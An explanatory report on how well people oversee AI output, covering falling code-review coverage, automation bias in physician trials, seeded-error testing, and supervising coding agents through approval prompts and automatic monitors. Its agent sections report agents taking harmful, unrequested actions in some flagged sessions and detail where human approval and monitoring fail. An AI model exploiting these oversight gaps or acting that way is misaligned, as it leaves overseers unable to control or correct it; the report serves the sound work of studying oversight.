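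This argument sets too high a standard for catching faults, since human review has no such proof either. It is much stronger when applied to understanding. An automated reviewer could catch every bug in a payment system and still leave the company with nobody who can explain why the system refused a payment. That may not matter for routine, easily reversed changes. But if someone will later have to explain a change, an organisation that automates the review needs another way to make sure a person understands it.

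### Open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues also measured review in 2,135 public code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted per quarter rose by 183%.

Most merged pull requests there still received a human review, whereas coverage collapsed at the company. The rate was about 80% for changes without detectable AI use, much as in early 2024. It was lower for AI-written changes, with a median monthly gap of 8.1 percentage points.

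The 8.1-point figure pools all pull requests, so a repository that merges ten times as many changes counts ten times as much. When Bodkin and colleagues instead calculated a rate for each repository and weighted it by the number of core contributors, the gap almost disappeared. In June 2026, the pooled rates were 78.8% for other changes and 71.2% for AI-written ones, while the weighted rates were 78.2% and 78.1%.

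In an invented example, one project has 20 core contributors, and humans review 80 of its 100 AI-written changes. Another project has one core contributor, and humans review 40 of its 100 AI-written changes. The pooled review rate is 60%, but it rises to about 78% if each project is weighted by its number of core contributors.

Both calculations are correct. The pooled rate measures how much AI-written code enters these projects without human review. The typical contributor does not appear to work on a project that reviews AI-written changes less often, according to the weighted rate. The low review rates probably come from a small number of projects that have few core contributors and merge many AI-written changes.

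Review coverage fell most sharply among 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, which Bodkin and colleagues call fleet operators. Humans reviewed about half of these accounts' merged changes in early 2024 and about 20% in June 2026. In repositories active throughout, the recent rate was around 40%. Fleet operators' share of merged pull requests rose from 4.7% to 15.2%. The researchers identified these accounts by volume alone, so the figures don't show how much of this work AI wrote.

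Review depth seems to have fallen more widely. In early 2024, human reviewers left 3.96 comments per thousand lines on the changes they reviewed. By June 2026, the rate had dropped to 1.82 for changes without detectable AI use and 1.44 for AI-written ones.

These figures probably overstate the decline in attention, because the changes got longer. The published totals imply that the average reviewed change without detectable AI use grew from about 366 lines to 603, while comments per change fell by a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.1, and comments per line fell by more than half. AI-written changes also received about 1.1 comments each in June 2026. The drop per change is the fairer measure of review depth if the extra lines are mostly padding, but the drop per line is fairer if they contain as many possible faults per line as before.

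The comparison between AI-written and other changes is also blurred. The researchers found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end, but many tools leave no trace, so the group without detectable AI use certainly contains some AI-assisted work.

### What the time per item can show

The time spent on each item can sometimes show that nobody reviewed the work properly. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The system involved predates current AI tools by many years.

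The system, PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for particular illnesses. It flagged the mismatches, and a company doctor signed the denials in batches. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors didn't open the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign fifty denials.

At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours in total. A few reviews could have been careful if the rest were almost instant, but the average limits how many. If reading a file properly takes at least two minutes, at most 1% of the claims could have had a proper reading, because those readings alone would take all 100 hours. In general, the share of real reviews can be no higher than the average review time divided by the shortest time a real review takes.

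According to an internal scorecard, one doctor denied about 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Over about 40 eight-hour working days, that leaves an average of less than ten seconds per claim.

Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that PxDx was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and it denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers. In its answer to a lawsuit that patients brought after the article appeared, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

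The courts haven't settled the dispute. In spring 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the suit go ahead but dismissed the claims that Cigna had improperly denied benefits, while allowing the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). Courthouse News reported that he also dismissed three plaintiffs because, by Cigna's account, PxDx had not evaluated their claims. A ruling at that stage doesn't decide the facts. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which both sides filed on 24 August, shows that they were still questioning witnesses and proposes 29 October for the plaintiffs' brief on whether the case can become a class action.

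If the reported times are right, doctors left nearly all the files unread. The times don't show how many denials were wrong, since a good list could give the right answer without a doctor. The list certainly gave some wrong answers. One patient appealed against the denial of a $350 vitamin D test, and seven months after the test an independent reviewer found that it had been medically necessary. Appeals are a poor guide to how common wrong denials were, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

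A long time spent on each item and a plausible number of approvals per day are both weak evidence that reviewers checked the work properly. A reviewer can leave a claim open over lunch, read the wrong document, or read the right one and still defer to the system.

### Limits on reviewer load

He and colleagues recommend planning for review capacity as carefully as for output. They advise companies to set targets for review coverage and depth alongside throughput, decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and monitor which code people no longer look at. The problem also arises outside software. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report prepared for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways in which systems of AI agents can fail. Agents that ask people to approve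 their actions also add to the amount people have to check.

None of this advice includes a numerical limit, but the insurer can calculate one from its reviewers' capacity. Suppose a reviewer needs at least six minutes to check a claim properly and has six hours a day for reviewing. Each reviewer can then check at most 60 claims a day, or 1,200 in a month of twenty working days. Checking all 20,000 claims in a month would take 17 reviewers, and the insurer's 500 hours amount to about four. The insurer is therefore about 13 reviewers short of full coverage, though the calculation doesn't settle whether it should hire them.

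The six-minute limit should be based on evidence. The insurer could plant known faults in the queue, vary the pace of review, and see when reviewers start to miss more of them. The right limit will differ between claims for a broken windscreen and a spinal injury, so a single limit for all claims would be too strict for some and too lax for others.

Staff can also game limits. If the organisation caps the number of items, staff can bundle several into one. If it sets a minimum review time instead, reviewers can leave the window open. Even without bundling, items can get larger. At the company in the study, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so a doubling of pull requests per reviewer understates how much more code each reviewer faced.

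A limit also needs a rule for what happens when reviewers reach it. The organisation can hold the remaining work until someone is free, or release it unreviewed and record this. If it releases work, the choice of items affects how many faults get through. Suppose 640 of 2,000 changes will go out without human review. If the team picks those changes at random and 2% of all changes are faulty, about 13 faulty ones will skip review. If it picks them only from a low-risk group with a fault rate of 0.5%, about three will. The team can test whether that group is low-risk by regularly checking a random sample of the changes it let through.

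## Whether reviewers catch errors

A reviewer can open a faulty claim, spend six minutes on it and still approve it. The detection rate is the share of faulty items that reviewers catch. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that they wrongly reject or change. The override rate is the share of all AI outputs that they reject or change, rightly or wrongly.

The override rate is by far the easiest of these measures to collect, because software can log it even when no one knows which items were faulty. Suppose two teams each check 1,000 AI-drafted decisions, of which 20 are faulty, and each team overrides 20 decisions.

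| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty decisions overridden | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Sound decisions overridden | 2 of 980 | 18 of 980 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 10% |
| False alarm rate | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Faulty decisions approved | 2 | 18 |

The override rates are identical, but Team B approves nine times as many faulty decisions. Team B is still doing slightly better than chance, since a team that overrode 20 decisions at random would catch 0.4 faults on average. A formula connects the rates:

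override rate = detection rate × fault rate + false alarm rate × (1 − fault rate)

An organisation can't work out what share of faults its reviewers catch from the override rate alone, because that rate also depends on how many decisions are faulty and how often reviewers override correct ones. If it has a rough idea of the fault rate, it can calculate an upper limit on the detection rate by dividing the override rate by the fault rate. For example, if 2% of decisions are faulty and reviewers override 0.5% of all decisions, they catch at most a quarter of the faults.

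Spain's police use an algorithm called Viogén to assess the risk of domestic violence. An external audit described by the EDPS found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. If Viogén was wrong in 5% of cases, that figure could be the same whether officers corrected every mistake or none. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluations of clinical AI should move beyond measures such as trust, reliance and acceptance, because current evaluations often don't show when the AI is useful to clinicians.

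### Automation bias and rare errors

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines two kinds of error that automation bias can lead to. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system didn't prompt them to. For example, a claims reviewer makes a commission error if she approves a refusal even though the policy in front of her covers the damage, and an omission error if she overlooks a forged receipt because the system didn't flag it.

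Researchers first described the bias in aviation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who drew on aviation, medicine and the military and attributed the problem to how people allocate their attention.

In an often-cited experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed were an AI product's suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These results don't carry over directly to a hospital, because the AI was simulated and an error rate of 12 in 40 is very high.

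The EDPS points out that people's vigilance declines when a system seldom fails. A reviewer who checks 60 claims a day sees more than one faulty claim a day if 2% are faulty, but only about one every eight working days if 0.2% are. At the lower rate, she gets little practice at recognising faults, and she would be right 99.8% of the time if she approved everything.

A better AI system can lower reviewers' detection rate and still reduce the number of faults that get through. Suppose the fault rate falls from 2% to 0.2% and the detection rate falls from 60% to 10%. Out of 10,000 items, reviewers would then miss 18 faults instead of 80. The organisation is better off, but its reviewers now catch only 2 of the 20 faults, which matters if the other 18 are serious.

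Reviewers sometimes stay vigilant. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of AI-assisted lung pathology in which the AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. Only 12 observations met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. This is reassuring, although pathologists may concentrate harder in a trial than in routine work. The count of 12 also doesn't give a detection rate, because it leaves out mistakes that the pathologist would have made without the AI.

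### Recent experiments on professionals

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the protocol for a randomised trial with physicians in Pakistan in *Trust or Verify?*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

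Physicians given error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those whose recommendations contained errors. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). That difference is averaged over all cases, including three in which both groups received error-free advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each affected case. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice may have been larger.

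A 2026 trial with a similar design, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. All 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, which contained errors in three of the six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). They saw both cues together, so the trial can't separate the cues' effects. The traffic light would also presumably mislead physicians when the three models make the same mistake.

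Neither trial measured how many errors the physicians noticed. A simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) is closer to ordinary review of AI drafts. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Epocrates reports that between 13 and 15 physicians did not address the errors adequately, which implies a detection rate of roughly 25% to 35%. According to Medical Economics, all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error, yet 75% considered the drafts safe.

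The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits (seven to nine physicians per draft). So perhaps four to eight physicians edited a faulty draft but left the error in it. This is a problem for anyone who counts edits as evidence of checking. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* notes that researchers commonly measure how much clinicians change AI-drafted replies by edit distance, the number of changes between draft and final text. By this measure, a physician who improves the greeting but overlooks the wrong dose would count as having intervened.

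In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied an AI system's own mistakes instead of planted ones. Their system, CORA, answers dermatology questions and cites medical sources. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether its citations supported it, and gave a final answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

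In 48 decisions, the physician's initial answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 31 of them (65%). They kept it in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they thought none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they thought at least one did. The researchers didn't assign supportive citations at random, and questions with a plausible wrong answer may be harder. Even so, these physicians would look much more reliable on one kind of AI mistake than on the other.

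All of these experiments come from medicine, and most used short written cases with far more errors than a working system should produce. Software reviewers can run the code, and auditors can ask for the original invoice, so their detection rates could be quite different. The difficulty of verifying an output does seem to matter. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to an algorithm more as its output gets harder to check independently. An organisation therefore has to measure its own detection rate, because it can't safely rely on one from a study of dermatologists.

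### Planting known faults

A seeded error is a known fault that an organisation places in the review stream to test whether reviewers catch it. The procedure is fairly simple:

1. Collect faults that have turned up in real work, and sort them by type and seriousness.
2. Copy each one into an otherwise ordinary item, and ask an expert to confirm that a competent reviewer with the usual documents could find it.
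3. Add the items to the queue at random times, without telling reviewers which they are.
4. Record what each reviewer does, and stop the item before it takes effect.
5. Divide the number of faults caught by the number planted, and tell reviewers afterwards what they caught and missed.

Airport security has an established method for testing whether reviewers catch errors. Real weapons in luggage are so rare that a screener's ordinary record gives almost no evidence of whether she would notice one. Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS recommends as a model for overseeing automated decisions, therefore inserts realistic but fictional threats into the X-ray images at unpredictable intervals. The screener learns immediately whether she caught or missed each one. These tests also help keep screeners alert, which changes the detection rate being measured, so the rate may no longer hold if the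 airport turns the system off.

Another advantage of a projected image is that there is no actual weapon to remove. An insurer that plants a false claim, however, has to make sure it never pays it, and a software company has to make sure a planted bug never reaches customers. Most of the work is in providing that safeguard and writing good test items. The reviewing takes little time, since 20 planted claims at six minutes each take two hours.

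A test with 20 seeded errors gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If reviewers catch 18 of them, the detection rate in the sample is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 68% to 99%. The lower end is the detection rate at which reviewers would have a 2.5% chance of catching 18 or more, and the upper end is the rate at which they would have a 2.5% chance of catching 18 or fewer. This calculation assumes that each error has the same chance of being caught, regardless of whether the others are caught.

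| Seeded errors caught | Rate in the sample | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 46% to 88% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83% to 100% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 94% |

A fall from 18 to 14 seeded errors caught between one quarter and the next could easily be chance. Ranking individual reviewers is even harder, because if ten reviewers see two seeded errors each, one who misses both may just have been unlucky. An organisation can pool several months' results to reduce the effect of chance, but it will then notice a decline later.

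The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for the possibility that planted faults differ from real ones, which is the most serious objection to seeding. Suppose the insurer's reviewers catch 95% of misread dates and 40% of misapplied exclusions. If the insurer plants equal numbers of each, it will measure a detection rate of 67.5%. But if four in five real faults are misapplied exclusions and the rest are misread dates, the true rate is 51%. The results from CORA suggest that real differences in detection between kinds of error can be at least this large.

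Reporting a separate detection rate for each type of fault solves much of this problem, because the organisation can then weight the rates by how often each type occurs. But the organisation can only plant types of fault that somebody has already found. If every reviewer has always missed a certain type, nobody will think to plant it, and the measured detection rate will probably be too high.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. A planted claim might have a customer number from the wrong series, or reviewers might warn each other about a planted claim for a flooded kitchen. The organisation can reduce this risk by building test items from recent claims and using each one only a few times. It can also compare how often reviewers catch an item on its first use and on later ones. A rise suggests that reviewers have learned to recognise the item, unless the catch rate for new items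 has risen too.

Planting test faults makes faults more common, even if the tests are perfectly disguised. The insurer's reviewers open 5,000 claims a month, about 100 of them faulty. Planting 20 more faulty claims raises the fault rate from 2% to about 2.4%, which is unlikely to change the result much by itself, whereas planting 100 would nearly double the rate. Reviewers who know that tests exist may also look harder. That is a benefit for as long as the tests continue, and the organisation should describe the result as its detection rate with testing in place.

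### Checking again and tracing back

Blind second review tests reviewers without planting artificial faults. The organisation draws a random sample of reviewed items, including those the first reviewer changed, and gives a second reviewer the original documents without the first reviewer's decision. If possible, the second reviewer should reach her own view before seeing the AI's output, so that the same fluent summary doesn't mislead both people. A third person settles any disagreement without knowing which reviewer reached which decision. The EDPS describes independent assessments of this kind as a parallel version of the "four-eyes principle", in which two people check a critical decision.

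The method takes a lot of time when faults are rare. To see 20 real faults at a fault rate of 2%, the second reviewer has to check about 1,000 claims. At six minutes each, that takes 100 hours, or a fifth of the insurer's monthly review time. Checking 20 seeded errors takes two hours. She may also need more than six minutes per claim, since repeating a review that was too quick the first time would be of little use.

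The second reviewer will miss faults too. Suppose the sample contains 20 faults, and the first reviewer caught 12 and the second found 15. If they miss faults independently, about nine will be on both lists. The organisation can estimate the first reviewer's detection rate as the share of the faults the second reviewer found that the first also caught. That is 9 out of 15, or 60%, which matches the true rate of 12 out of 20.

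Two people with the same training often miss the same faults. If 11 of the 15 faults the second reviewer finds are also on the first reviewer's list, the estimated detection rate rises to 73%, although the first reviewer still caught only 12 of 20, or 60%. Blind second review therefore tends to overstate detection, especially for faults that are hard for anyone to spot. Using a more experienced second reviewer with more time reduces the bias, and a few seeded errors in her own queue would show how much she misses.

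A random sample contains the faults that actually occur, and it can reveal new kinds of fault to seed later. It also measures false alarms, which seeded errors cannot do. However, the EDPS points out that sampling in general may find a harmful decision too late to prevent the harm, because the review takes place after the event.

Defect tracing starts from faults that come to light on their own, through a complaint, an appeal, a failed payment or a bug report. For each fault, the organisation finds out whether a human reviewed the item, who reviewed it and what they could see at the time. If nobody opened the item, the fault counts as a gap in review coverage, not a failure of detection. The organisation then compares the faults that reviewers caught with those they let through.

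Tracing uses real faults with known consequences, so it is the best of these methods for learning which misses matter. However, many faults are never discovered. The insurer's reviewers catch 60 of the 100 faulty claims they open each month. If 10 of the other 40 are discovered within six months, the insurer will calculate a detection rate of 60 out of 70, or 86%, when the true rate is 60%. The calculated rate will be highest for recent months, because their faults have had the least time to be discovered. Comparisons between months are fair only if each month has had the same follow-up period.

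The severity of this bias depends on the type of work. Reid and colleagues observe that errors in software surface quickly and that programs can check the output, whereas checking legal work takes a qualified practitioner. A bug that crashes a payment page will be traced within hours if someone is on duty. A weak clause in a contract may do no harm and go unnoticed until the parties have a dispute, which may never happen.

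Since these methods fail in different ways, using two together is much better than perfecting one. An insurer might plant 20 errors a month and have a second reviewer check 1,000 claims blind once a year. If reviewers catch 90% of the planted errors but only 60% of the errors the second reviewer finds, the planted errors are probably too easy to spot.

### When review adds errors

Reviewers can also make work worse by changing outputs that were right. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Martech Zone gives an effect size of −0.23, about a quarter of a standard deviation, but wrongly describes the combinations as worse than "either working alone". A combination can do better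 than the person alone and still do worse than the AI alone.

The average hides differences between tasks. According to MIT Sloan, combinations of people and AI tended to do well on tasks where people outperform the AI and on tasks that involve creating content. Where people do worse than the AI, letting them make the final decision lowered accuracy. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) gives the example of spotting fake reviews, where the AI alone was right 73% of the time.

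Those experiments predate most current language models, but later trials have had broadly similar results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians in which those with access to GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, against 74% for those without. The difference was not statistically significant, and GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the physicians without access. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a newer randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses, whether they saw its output before or after forming their own opinion. The physicians with AI still did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

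CORA fits this pattern too. The published figures imply that it answered 168 of 192 questions correctly (87.5%), while physicians who had seen its answers were right 82.6% of the time. The comparison is rough because the physicians' figure covers more questions. The main change since the meta-analysis is that people now gain more from the AI's help, but the evidence that they improve on the AI's answers is still weak.

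Whether a reviewer helps depends on both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. If every correct catch removes an error and every false alarm creates one, review reduces the number of errors only when:

detection rate × fault rate > false alarm rate × (1 − fault rate)

In the example of the two teams, each team reviews work that contains 20 errors. Team A removes 18 and adds 2, leaving 4. Team B removes 2 and adds 18, leaving 36, so the work would have fewer errors without Team B's review.

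A useful reviewer can become harmful as the AI improves. Suppose she catches 60% of errors and wrongly changes 1% of correct items. If 2% of items contain errors, she removes 12 errors from every 1,000 items and adds about 10. If 0.5% do, she removes 3 and still adds about 10. Medical Economics reports on an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* that makes the related argument that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also tends to be better than the two together.

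This objection is strong, but it applies only when the reviewer's decision is final and all errors matter equally. An organisation can have a second person check each override before it takes effect. This removes many false alarms and adds little work, because overrides are few. Errors also differ in seriousness. Delaying ten sound windscreen claims may be acceptable if it means catching one wrongly refused spinal injury claim. To decide, the organisation needs the two rates for each kind of error, which it can't get from the whole team's average accuracy score.

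### Has anyone published a detection rate?

It is unclear whether any organisation has published the share of errors its reviewers caught over a period in which its use of AI grew. The software company that He and colleagues studied is among the best-documented cases of such growth, but they measured review coverage, comments and reverts rather than the share of errors caught. The six UK audit firms did not formally monitor how their tools affected audit quality. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* finds that researchers have documented what AI agents can do more convincingly than they have documented any independent verification of the agents' work.

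*READY or Not*, by researchers at the AI company Scale AI, shows how much can depend on the missing number. It proposes a way to decide whether an organisation can rely on an AI agent when people review only some of its work. The agent's confidence in each answer determines whether the organisation accepts the answer or sends it to a person. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then:

reliability = share accepted × success rate of accepted work + share reviewed × success rate of reviewed work

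Suppose the organisation accepts 70% of cases without review, and 80% of those are right. People review the other 30% and get 90% of them right. Overall reliability is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 83%. If reviewers actually get only 60% right, reliability is 74%.

The paper's case study, on auditing medical records, assumes that reviewers get 90% of their cases right. Given the agents' results, overall reliability then cannot exceed 90%, however capable the agent. The paper tests other values and proposes reporting the lowest reviewer success rate at which the arrangement would still meet its target, which gives an organisation a specific claim to test. In the example above, with a target of 76%, reviewers would need to get at least two-thirds of their cases right, before any allowance for sampling error.

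The success rate counts every reviewed case that ends up right, including those that were right to begin with, so a rate of 90% doesn't mean that reviewers catch 90% of faults. If 2% of the cases sent to reviewers are faulty, reviewers who approve everything have a success rate of 98% and a detection rate of zero. The success rate is more informative when the agent sends its most doubtful cases, since many of them will be wrong. An organisation that adopts the READY approach should therefore report how many of the reviewed cases were faulty on arrival, and how many of those the reviewers corrected.

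## Supervising agents: approvals, interventions and limits set in advance

An AI agent can pay an invoice or delete a file before anyone looks at its work, so its supervisor has to choose when to check. The supervisor can approve each action beforehand, watch the agent and interrupt it if necessary, or set limits on what it may do and check the results afterwards.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, asked Sheldon Mills to examine how AI could change retail finance. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) describes five roles people can have as an AI system takes on more of the work. The table applies these roles to the invented insurer, with a suggested measure of oversight for each.

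| Human role | What happens at the insurer | A measure of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | A claims handler asks the AI system to summarise a policy | Share of wrong summaries that she notices |
| Collaborator | She and the system work out a settlement together | Share of its bad suggestions that she corrects |
| Consultant | The system draws up a settlement plan and asks for her preferences | Share of flawed plans that she redirects |
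| Approver | The system prepares a payment and she authorises it | Share of wrong payments that she refuses |
| Observer | The system pays claims within agreed limits and she monitors the results | Share of wrong payments that she finds, and how soon |

Mills describes the "consultant" in two ways. In one passage the AI system recommends and the person decides, while in another the system leads and the person only gives guidance. A firm that uses the label should say which meaning it intends, because only the first clearly leaves the decision with a person.

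*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay cited by Mills, argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, however capable it is. The insurer could require an agent to ask before paying a £20,000 injury claim but let it pay £200 windscreen claims without asking. Its supervisor would then be an approver for the injury claim and an observer for the windscreen claims. Mills expects retail finance to develop roughly this way, with more automation for routine, reversible tasks and stronger controls for actions that involve a lot of money or matter to a customer's outcome.

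### The arithmetic of approval

Suppose one person supervises 20 agents, and each asks for approval every ten minutes. She receives 120 requests an hour, which leaves 30 seconds for each if she does no other work. In that time she has to remember what the agent was doing, read the proposed action and decide whether to approve it.

If a proper check takes two minutes, the supervisor can answer only 30 requests an hour, enough for five agents at most. If all 20 agents stop until she replies, each approval allows ten minutes of work. Her 30 approvals then allow 300 minutes of work out of a possible 1,200, so the agents are idle three-quarters of the time. Her manager will notice idle agents much sooner than careless approvals.

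Some companies already run too many agents for people to approve every action. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. If each agent asked for approval every ten minutes and each answer took 30 seconds, 1,500 people would have to be answering requests at all times. The average load is lower at OpenAI, whose research organisation uses 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). At that rate of requests, about three agents per person would make about 19 requests an hour, and researchers could spend three minutes on each only if they did no research.

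### How supervision changes with experience

Much of the public evidence on how people supervise agents comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) compared users with different amounts of experience. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could switch to automatic approval.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
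|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Experienced users interrupt Claude at nearly twice the rate of new users, but they still leave more than 90% of turns alone. A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Anthropic interprets the increase as a change of strategy, in which new users check actions one by one and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the increase less weight, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

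The figures are also consistent with users growing complacent. They may turn on automatic approval because the prompts annoy them, then notice only the most obvious failures. When Anthropic had Claude classify why users interrupted it, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% were because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and a user can stop a slow agent without having read any of its work. In 7%, the user had received enough help to carry on alone.

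There are other possible explanations for the rise. Anthropic points out that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. These users may also have been different from other users to begin with. The automatic-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. Rejecting a command at a prompt is also as much an intervention as stopping the agent a minute later. If the interruption rate excludes those rejections, total interventions could have fallen while interruptions rose.

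The following data would help to separate the two readings.

| Data to collect | Result that suggests skilled monitoring | Result that suggests complacency |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions planted in agents' work | Experienced users stop at least as many as newer users | Experienced users stop fewer |
| Time of each interruption | Users usually step in before the harmful action takes effect | Users usually step in after the damage is visible |
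| Independent recheck of uninterrupted turns | The recheck finds few faults | The recheck finds many faults |
| The same users on similar tasks over time | Interruptions fall only when faults do | Interruptions fall although faults don't |

The third comparison has to allow for the difficulty of the work, because a user with an excellent agent could pay no attention and still leave few faults. Planted actions avoid this problem because the tester controls how many there are.

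### A test with dangerous commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a planted, clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no harm.

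The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's auto mode, an automatic check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline that *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

This is good evidence that people who approve a long series of actions pay less attention to each one. It doesn't show whether experienced users who turn off the prompts and watch the agent do any better. But their choice looks less reckless, since with the prompts on they may have been catching only one dangerous command in seven.

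Anthropic was testing its own product to justify changing a default setting. The testers also had little reason to worry about code that wasn't theirs, and engineers working on their own company's systems might refuse more commands. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the automatic check blocks safe ones, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

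In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve requests without reviewing them, but the approval rate, like an override rate, also depends on how many requests deserved refusal. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. They may read plans more carefully, or a plan may contain more to disagree with. Either way, asking people to approve a plan before work starts seems a more promising use of their judgement than asking them to approve individual commands along the way.

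Anthropic also used an AI model to grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. This grading identified serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The result agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen it to suit the task. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so auto mode will look safer than it is if the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in that mode.

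A company that requires human approval also has to check that it happens. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin in a mode that skips all permission prompts, so a company could have a written approval policy and still have a large amount of work that nobody approved.

### What AI companies publish about their own work

Anthropic and OpenAI publish some figures on how their researchers work with agents. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint, the measure uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). "Leads" is AL4, which means a person gives Claude a broad instruction and then supervises while it does most of the task. Anthropic built the measure from internal records, including Slack messages.

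The 26% figure describes how Anthropic divides the work between people and Claude, but it is weak evidence of how well people supervise their share of AL4 work. If a supervisor accepts everything without reading it, the task is close to AL5 in practice, but a record that names her as supervisor may look the same as if she had read it all.

Anthropic separately reports that an automatic monitor checks every agent action before it takes place. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. Another system examines agents' activity afterwards, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and sends about 50 of the highest-priority cases to people.

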